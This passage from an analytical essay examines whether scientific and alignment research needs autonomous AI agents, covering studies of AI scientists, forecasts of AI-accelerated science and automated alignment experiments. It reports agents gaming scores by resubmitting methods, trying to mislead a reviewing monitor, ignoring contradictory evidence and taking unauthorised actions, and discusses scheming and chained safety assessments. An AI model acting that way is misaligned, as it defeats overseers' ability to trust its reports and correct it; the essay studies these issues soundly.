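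*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with more than 25,000 runs across eight kinds of task, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a simulation of molten glass. Others required forming and testing hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating it and watching for colours, with a limited amount of sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 60% when there were three to five possible ions but 28% when there were 15 or more.

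To see how the agents reasoned, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in a sample of runs, and experts checked some of the labels. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of these runs, and revised a belief in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%. An appendix gives much lower rates of revision, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, so the exact figure is uncertain.

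In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a structure for an unknown molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The model wrote that this ruled out the structure. It then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the structure anyway.

The molecular biologists Dunbar observed took surprises more seriously, but he was watching laboratory meetings, and Ríos-García and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which ran on a newer model, had almost the opposite fault of dropping ideas after a single small failure. Agents that hold on to an idea too long or give it up too soon are misjudging how much a result should count.

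In a further experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier run, so they inherited the steps already taken. Inheriting the first one or two steps of a successful run was enough to improve their results on a procedural task. On tasks that required hypotheses, they improved only if they inherited all but the last one or two steps. Inheriting the late steps of a failed run cut their success rate on those tasks to 12% or less. The inherited steps were fixed, however, whereas a chemist supervising the work could respond to an agent's next mistake.

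### Comparing the model with the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues also compared how much the model and its scaffold matter. They ran each model in two scaffolds, measured its reasoning ability with separate questions, and fitted a statistical model to the agents' success rates. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the kind and difficulty of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues cite the figures for reasoning ability and the scaffold.

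Both scaffolds ran the model in a loop with tools, so both made it an agent. They differed mainly in whether the model requested tools in its running text or in a structured format. No version of the test had a person steer the model, so the result doesn't show that agency accounts for only 1.5% of success.

The percentages also depend on what Ríos-García and colleagues chose to compare, which was three very different models and two rather similar scaffolds. If three models scored 20, 50 and 80 on average, and one scaffold always scored four points more than the other, the variance between models would be 600 and the variance between scaffolds would be 4, so the scaffold would account for less than 1% of the total. If the models scored 48, 50 and 52 instead, the variance between them would be about 2.7, and the same four-point difference would account for 60%.

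The statistical model also gave each scaffold one average effect for all three models, so it could not capture a large effect on a single model. For example, on the easiest chemical synthesis planning tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 5% in one scaffold and 78% in the other. It made formatting errors in 41% of its runs, which may explain much of the gap.

The comparison suggests that changing how a model calls its tools will do little to improve poor reasoning. It doesn't show whether more elaborate scaffolds would help, because the team excluded those with separate planning stages, richer memory or several cooperating agents.

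### A test that would isolate agency

To find out whether a discovery needs an agent, researchers would have to keep the model, budget and problem the same and vary only how the next step is chosen. In one arm, the model would choose every step. In another, a skilled person would choose, using the same model for predictions and analysis. In a third, a fixed rule would choose, such as always running the experiment with the most expected information gain per day. The third system as a whole would still be an agent, but people could read the rule that chose its steps.

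If the model solved problems that the person could not solve however long she took, this would support the claim that some discoveries need an agent. If both solved them but she took much longer, it would support the claim about speed. If she did as well in about the same time, neither claim would hold for those problems. The researchers would also have to separate her steering from her knowledge, since she might succeed only because she knew more chemistry than the model. They could do this by adding a version in which she could choose only from next steps the model had suggested.

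None of the five studies makes this comparison. In the first two, the models only proposed hypotheses and didn't have to choose a next step. In the study by Si and colleagues, people carried out every project. In the two studies of belief revision, the model always directed the work, and the poor results count against trusting those models to direct research. They don't show that tools are enough, because an oracle built on the same model could have the same faults. None of the five studies measured how far a person could correct those faults.

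Some studies described earlier come closer to a controlled test. SAGA ran with and without scientists reviewing its objectives, and often did about as well without the scientists. King's group had a fixed rule and people each choose experiments in yeast genetics, and the two did about equally well. But a computer could score most of SAGA's results, and the yeast task was narrow, with a known set of possible answers.

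The ion-identification task would be a practical place to start because the simulation already exists, the answers are known, and even the best agent has plenty of room to improve. A chemist could choose the reagents in one arm while the model interpreted the colours. If the agent solved 50% of the problems and the chemist 30%, the study would need about 90 problems in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is feasible with simulated solutions, but it would be much harder with open-ended questions like the two Kirgis and colleagues used, because experts have to judge every answer.

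## What forecasts of AI-accelerated science assume about autonomy

Until someone runs a test like that, anyone who forecasts how much AI will speed up science has to make an assumption about who will direct the research. The size of the predicted speed-up often depends on that assumption.

### A virtual biologist

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), one of the best-known optimistic forecasts, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

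The AI that Dario Amodei describes in "Machines of Loving Grace" would work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. In biology, it would design experiments and have robots or people carry them out, as a principal investigator does with graduate students. Amodei says the most common misconception about his view is that he means a tool for analysing data.

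Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came late. Biologists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes.

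Amodei's argument is about a shortage of talent, since he thinks many more creative human researchers could also produce the tenfold gain. A biologist who asked an oracle which natural mechanisms might make good tools could perhaps have reached CRISPR sooner, though that question is easy to think of in hindsight. His proof of principle is AlphaFold, which he calls a narrow tool and which does not select research questions.

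Anthropic's work with biologists has so far been more modest. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are using Anthropic's agents to analyse and annotate data and coordinate work, tasks that can make projects take years.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it gives a rough idea of how much time autonomy could save.

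Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 on steering and 90 on technical work. If AI does the technical work 20 times faster, that part takes 4.5 days. With people still steering, the project takes 14.5 days, which is about 6.9 times faster. If AI also does the steering 20 times faster, the project takes 5 days.

Now suppose that 30 of the 100 days are laboratory time that nobody can shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. Steering still takes people 10 days, and the other 60 days of work shrink to 3. The project takes 43 days if people steer and 33.5 if AI does.

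| Project | Speed-up if people steer | Speed-up if AI steers |
|---|---|---|
| Purely digital | 6.9 | 20 |
| 30% fixed laboratory time | 2.3 | 3.0 |

With AI steering instead of people, the digital project goes 2.9 times as fast, but the laboratory project only 1.3 times as fast. Autonomy therefore saves the most time in purely digital research. Similarly, Anthropic observes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where checking is relatively fast.

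### What the arithmetic leaves out

A person can steer several projects at once. Each digital project needs 10 days of her attention, so by overlapping them she could finish one every 10 days instead of one every 14.5. With enough equipment, she could finish laboratory projects at the same rate, but no faster. An AI that steered the projects itself would remove this limit, so autonomy can matter in laboratories too.

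Amodei forecasts tenfold faster progress partly because he supposes that most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so many can proceed in parallel. A single project can't speed up that much if 30% of it is fixed laboratory time, which would limit it to running 3.3 times faster, however intelligent the AI is. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too much would have to go right the first time.

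People may also choose better projects than the AI does. In the digital example, human steering is worth the delay only if people's projects succeed at least 2.9 times as often as the AI's, say 29% of the time rather than 10%. In the laboratory example, 13% rather than 10% is enough. Today's agents could easily fall short by that much, since those tested by Kirgis and colleagues quickly dropped their ideas. If the AI chose better projects than people did, autonomy would be worth having even where it saved no time, unless people could take the AI's advice.

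The 10% for steering is also only an assumption, and it could change as AI improves. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has sketched three futures and thinks it is heading for the one in which people keep control of direction, but a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Even at the lower figure, each piece of work could take at most a hundredth of the human labour it takes now. People could manage this only by making fewer, broader decisions, as a biologist would if she approved Adam's 20 hypotheses instead of its thousand experiments a day.

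So far, the human share of the work has sometimes grown rather than shrunk. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code.

Finally, these calculations count finished projects, and finishing more of them may not advance science. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, make this argument in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They cite studies in which breakthroughs have not kept pace with the exponential growth in papers, and they call this the production-progress paradox. They worry that AI will make it worse, because publishing more papers helps academics' careers and AI makes papers easier to produce. Researchers who don't fully understand the AI tools also make errors that others have to find.

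Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies whether people or machines direct the research. An autonomous system that wrote papers 20 times faster would help only if it also chose better questions or checked its own work well, and a forecast based on speed alone gives no reason to expect either.

### Forecasts about AI research

Autonomy should save a lot of time in AI research, since most of the work is digital. Better AI can also help build the next AI, creating a feedback loop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expect this to lead to fully automated AI research and others who see only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

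*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, assumes that AI takes over directing research in stages. Once the AI systems at the scenario's fictional company are better than its best programmers, algorithms improve about four times as fast as they would with people alone. At that stage, the best human researchers still contribute some "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments. When AI surpasses them at that too, progress becomes about 50 times as fast as with people alone. The team has since revised its dates, but its later model still has AI automate coding first and research taste afterwards.

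The later systems in the story are faster and more intelligent as well as more autonomous, so the jump from 4 to 50 does not measure autonomy alone. By then, most of the company's staff can no longer contribute usefully. This is close to claiming that some discoveries need an agent, but the scenario assumes it without evidence.

OpenAI's targets also separate technical work from steering. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike the intern, the researcher could set its own research questions, according to Fortune, but OpenAI still expects it to work under human supervision. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark goes further, giving a 60%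 chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in human researchers or computing power. The existing researchers could go on steering, so this doesn't require full automation. In the simplest version, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

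- **The return to research**, or how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities.** This is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
- **The effect of AI's abilities on research**, or how much one more point on the index adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this directly.

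Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is roughly a 9% gain per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), while a 15% gain per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

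Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, two co-authors at METR, which tests AI systems, call these estimates very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

In the model, human steering can be a bottleneck. If agents lack taste, adding more of them brings diminishing returns. The model also separates abilities that improve AI from those useful elsewhere, so AI research could accelerate while chemistry did not, especially if AI improved mainly at tasks with answers that are easy to check.

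The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI's abilities can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time each round of the feedback loop takes quickly approaches zero. A person spending a day on one decision in every round would be enough to prevent this, as would a training run that always took a week. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so human steering would rule out only the most explosive forecasts.

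### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, which means it does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude is not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

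According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would include identifying the problem and working out what to do. An increase in the share that Claude leads therefore doesn't show that Claude is choosing more of the research problems.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Anthropic's model Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Outside evaluators have not confirmed the result. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also warned that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

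OpenAI measures how often people intervene. Over six months in 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 26% and does not contradict it, because Claude can lead a task in Anthropic's sense even if the supervisor corrects it several times.

OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of the text its agents produce. That fraction probably understates the agents' influence on the direction of the work, since they can advise dropping a project in one sentence. But Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, also finds that people usually make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it.

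None of these measures shows what share of a project's time is spent on human steering, which is the number used in the bottleneck arithmetic. An intervention might take ten seconds or an afternoon. The laboratories could provide a closer estimate by reporting how long their agents sit idle while waiting for a person's decision.

Evidence on whether AI makes better research decisions than people is limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals.

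Even if a model always chose better, a researcher could take its choices as advice, so the comparison doesn't show that any discovery needs an agent. The forecasts offer no evidence for such a need either. They mostly assume that people are too few or too slow to direct all the research AI could do, which is the claim about speed.

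## Which kinds of alignment research need agentic AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out whether they do. Many AI companies plan to automate it, according to *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*.

Whether research requires agents is a more urgent question in alignment than in chemistry or biology, because if only agents could do alignment research, people would have to trust them before knowing how to make them trustworthy. A chemist who wrongly trusts an agent may get a poor battery, but she will find out when she tests it. In alignment, the same mistake may produce a faulty method for deciding whether the next AI is safe, and a company may release a dangerous system before anyone notices the fault.

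### The circular problem

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a common version of the plan. Researchers first become convinced that one agent is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own objective. That agent helps to show that a slightly more capable successor is not scheming, the successor does the same for the next agent, and people hand over more of the work each time. An early mistake can undermine every later assessment. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in ten assessments would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

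Replacing the agents with oracles would reduce the risk that the research system itself does harm during the research. This risk is real, since AI agents in tests and training runs repeatedly took unauthorised actions in 2026. Oracles would still need to be trustworthy, because people who believe an oracle's wrong answer may release the same dangerous system.

People can rely on a result they have checked without trusting whatever produced it. The circular problem is therefore worst for work that needs an agent and produces results people cannot check. Some kinds of alignment research fit this description more than others.

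### Five kinds of alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues call a research task crisp if experts can agree whether someone has done it correctly, and fuzzy if they cannot. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The table sorts alignment research roughly by how easy it is to check and by what agency would add.

| Kind of work | Length of the loop | Cost of checking | What a predictor or oracle could supply | What an agent adds |
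|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis, such as deciding what counts as deception by an AI | Days to years | High: experts disagree, and a bad argument can survive for a long time | Arguments, objections and counterexamples | Little by acting; perhaps a longer train of thought |
| Formal proof | Minutes to months per theorem | Low for the proof, high for whether the theorem describes real safety | Proofs and intermediate steps | Repeated attempts against a proof checker, which a search tool could also make |
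| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network | Minutes to days per experiment | Moderate: researchers can alter the network and see what changes | Labels for parts of the network, and guesses about their function | Long series of small experiments, each depending on the last |
| Behavioural evaluation | Minutes to hours per test | Low for the score, high for whether it predicts behaviour in real use | Test questions, and classification of the answers | Long conversations that follow up odd answers |
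| Training experiments | Half an hour to weeks | Low if a good benchmark exists | Methods to try, and forecasts of their results | Writing, running and revising hundreds of experiments |

Predictors already do some of the work in alignment research. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists labelling neurons, monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and finding transcripts in which a model pretends to be aligned. None of these tasks requires the AI to decide what to investigate next.

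In interpretability research, an agent starts to help when testing a hypothesis takes many experiments. Suppose a researcher suspects that one part of a network becomes active when the user is mistaken. A predictor can suggest that hypothesis from examples. To test it, she suppresses that part and sees whether the model stops correcting people. If the model still corrects them about dates but not about medicine, she needs another experiment, and perhaps fifty more after that. She could choose each one with an oracle's help, but an agent could run them overnight.

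Formal proof needs less agency, for the reason Yudkowsky gave when he made an exception for mathematics. But a computer checks only the theorem it is given. A proof that a filter blocks every sentence on a list of dangerous instructions can be correct and still not cover paraphrases. Somebody has to notice that the theorem is about the wrong thing, which is conceptual work.

Agency therefore seems to add most to experiments, where people can check at least some of the results, and least to conceptual analysis, where checking is hardest. That makes the circular problem less severe than it first appears, unless Byrnes is right that inventing ideas requires a system that keeps trying to make progress in its own thinking.

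### Handing the research to AI

OpenAI made automated alignment research an official goal in July 2023, when it announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To make this researcher trustworthy, the team planned to use AI to help people judge work they found hard to evaluate, to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to train some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether the team's tests detected them. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over four years. Leike left for Anthropic in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

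Leike had set out the reasoning a year before the announcement, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that the first system would only have to be aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. He thought people could supervise such a system because evaluating research is generally easier than producing it. One commenter on the essay agreed that weak AI helpers were extremely important, but thought delegation could fail in so many ways that people should also do alignment research in advance.

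In his April 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith calls safe automation the key question for solving alignment. His longer essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), recommends that AI first automate the research that experiments and formal methods can check, and that people then use the results and the extra labour to make progress on conceptual questions. His hopes depend on the AI not scheming and on people investing enough time and resources, which they may not have if other AI research is moving quickly.

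In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is the person giving the instructions. He uses the example of a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The client knows too little to see that the request is impossible, or to tell a good expert from a confident fraud.

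Wentworth argues that trial and error cannot fix this, because clients cannot correct failures they do not notice. Better interfaces would help a little, but their designers must already know which mistakes to prevent. He advises people who hope to hand the problem to AI to become better alignment researchers themselves, since even partial understanding makes a client harder to mislead.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that he had neglected the main hope of the people he was criticising, that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would have no more success in convincing others than someone who had not. The reviewer still thought the approach would work only for people who moved one step at a time, considered each proposal at length and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

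None of this depends much on whether the AI is an agent. Wentworth's client could misread an oracle's answer as easily as an agent's, and Leike's reviewer could check a proposal from either equally well. But an agent makes the client's problem worse in one respect, because it makes many small decisions he never sees.

### Keeping people in charge of the research

Others have looked for ways to use AI in alignment research without building agents. *Cyborgism* (Kees-Dupuis and janus, 2023) proposes that people supply all the agency while working with language models trained only to predict text, not on human ratings. Such a model drifts off topic and has no stable aim, which makes it a poor research assistant but a good source of unusual ideas.

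Kees-Dupuis and janus's main example of a suitable tool is Loom, which shows several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The researcher explores some branches, cuts off others and writes parts of the text herself, so her preferences alone steer the process. They acknowledge that the evidence for a speedup in research was mostly anecdotal.

They reject oracles as well as agents, because they think building an oracle brings people much closer to building a dangerous agent. A good oracle and an agent both need to aim at correct answers, keep track of a long argument, know the present state of the world and avoid frequent mistakes. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since given agents many of these abilities directly.

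Kees-Dupuis and janus also see a constant temptation to add agency. They compare a useful tool to a missile whose shape and launcher an engineer can improve. She cannot predict the wind, so at some point the easiest improvement is a computer that lets the missile steer itself. Similarly, a laboratory that used Loom could record which branches its researchers chose and train a model to choose for them. This would save time, but the researchers would then share control of the work with the model.

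*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what someone would observe in a given situation. To get alignment research from the model, a person describes a situation in which good research exists, such as a website showing a paper from years in the future, and the model predicts the paper's contents.

The danger is that the model may predict a paper written by a misaligned AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an AI writes the papers by the chosen date, and that otherwise people write them. Suppose also that 1% of human papers and 50% of the AI's papers appear to contain a complete solution. If the prompt asks for a complete solution, the chance that the predicted author is the AI rises from 10% to about 85% (0.05 ÷ 0.059). Asking for more impressive research therefore makes the answer less trustworthy. Hubinger and his co-authors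 suggest describing situations in which a human author is more likely, and asking for less impressive research.

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, which would not imitate any author, as a tool for finding out whether and how people could safely build superintelligent agents. A researcher might ask it how likely a proposed training method is to produce an agent that deceives its users. Bengio and colleagues consider this safer than giving the research to agents whose goals nobody has verified.

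This would weaken the circular problem, but people would still have to know that Scientist AI's training had worked before relying on its answers about the next system. They could test its honesty on questions with known answers, but no past record can show how well it estimates the behaviour of a kind of agent that does not exist yet.

### Training experiments in detail

The best evidence on automated alignment research comes from training experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, reduced measured safety failures such as political bias.

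In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published a larger test. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, one fault at a time:

- giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy)
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in data
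- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a badly chosen measure of success
- answering confidently when uncertain

For each fault, the work went as follows.

1. Four agents surveyed the published methods.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
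3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules.
4. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The agents repeated the last four steps for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress.

People had already made most of the decisions that are hard to check. They chose the faults, the models to correct and three to five benchmarks for each fault. They also set the computing budget and the rules, which banned using benchmark data and copying a stronger model's behaviour. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

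On each benchmark, a method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect 1. If the original model scored 0.4 and the new one 0.7, the method had closed half the gap (0.3 ÷ 0.6). The scoring program combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of three gaps would score zero, although its ordinary average is 50%. This stopped agents from doing well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

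The agents found improvements for all ten faults. Their top methods beat the original models on unseen benchmarks, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better than the original models in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that holds long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The Petri results are the most convincing because nobody used them to choose which method to report.

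### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 people for ideas on seven of the ten faults. The participants had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas. The team then ran each idea as written and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

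Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison was uneven because the agents could see their results and try again, while the researchers could not. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage, and a researcher who saw that result would have changed something. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 percentage points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. That error could not explain the difference on deception, but it could matter where the results were close. Chen, Wen and Kirchner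 accept both objections and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. This suggests that the agents did not need a person to choose their starting point, at least on problems with a large literature and a clear score. But the researchers did not guide the runs after the start, and the agents were free to abandon the idea. Nobody tested how well a person would do by reading each result and choosing the next method with the same model's help.

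Such a person might well have found equally good methods, because she could see from the score what to improve. If she spent 15 minutes choosing each of the 150 methods, she would need 37.5 hours, or about a working week, while the agents took at most two days. Running five agents for 48 hours would also cost only about $960 in model fees, not counting the graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. The result supports the claim that human direction slows research down, but it is weak evidence that these discoveries needed an agent.

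A further test supports the same conclusion. On sycophancy, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with a literature survey and 20.7% without it. They closed 23.3% when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. An oracle could receive both the survey and the earlier results in its prompt. But each condition had only one run, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

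### Cheating and the next generation

Another set of monitors looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal. None of the methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported came from cheating, but their count includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. The researchers warn that an agent that optimized harder for its score might tamper with the evaluation.

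They also tested one step in the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which a slightly weaker model aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri test of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples.

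This time Sonnet was optimising directly for the Petri score, so the score is weaker evidence than in the main experiment. It also covers only the ten faults that people had listed, so a new model could improve on all ten and still have another fault that nobody had thought to test for.

### From measurable faults to conceptual problems

Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard for people to supervise. Even for measurable faults, they did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that researchers at the leading companies might have had better ideas than their 28 participants.

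There is no benchmark for conceptual problems, such as how to find out what a model really believes when it knows more than the people questioning it. Somebody must first decide what evidence would show that a method works. An agent could propose a benchmark and then do well on it, but if the benchmark were subtly wrong, every later method that scored well on it would share the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons people might miss such mistakes more often in AI's work than in their own. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers may not look for them. It can also produce more research than anyone can review carefully.

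Even a set of correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each favour the view that a new model is not scheming by 2 to 1, and that scheming and not scheming were equally likely beforehand. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that the theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers provide no evidence either way if it is wrong. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or fifty times as high. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to share such an assumption.

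Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement because later experiments corrected it. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and they abandoned this idea after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because they could discover their mistake only by releasing a dangerous AI. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay also points out that companies can judge progress in AI's abilities by objective measures such as revenue, while judging alignment ultimately depends on fallible people.

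The two NeurIPS projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents are better evidence about open-ended work than the ten faults. In those projects, the agents did the engineering well but dropped ideas too early and drew conclusions from weak evidence. The projects' questions were still about experiments, so the agents would probably find conceptual problems harder.

Success with measurable faults could still help indirectly, as Carlsmith hopes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Agents could run many such experiments, giving non-experts different kinds of AI help and comparing their judgments with the experts'. The results would show which kinds of help make people better judges, but not whether the same help would work on problems no expert can judge.

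Some remaining obstacles call for better predictors rather than more agency. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect progress to slow when a fault appears only after days of work, because an agent can no longer try hundreds of methods. They suggest training one system to forecast whether a method will work before anyone runs it, and another to forecast which new faults a model is likely to have. A person could use either forecast to decide what to test next.
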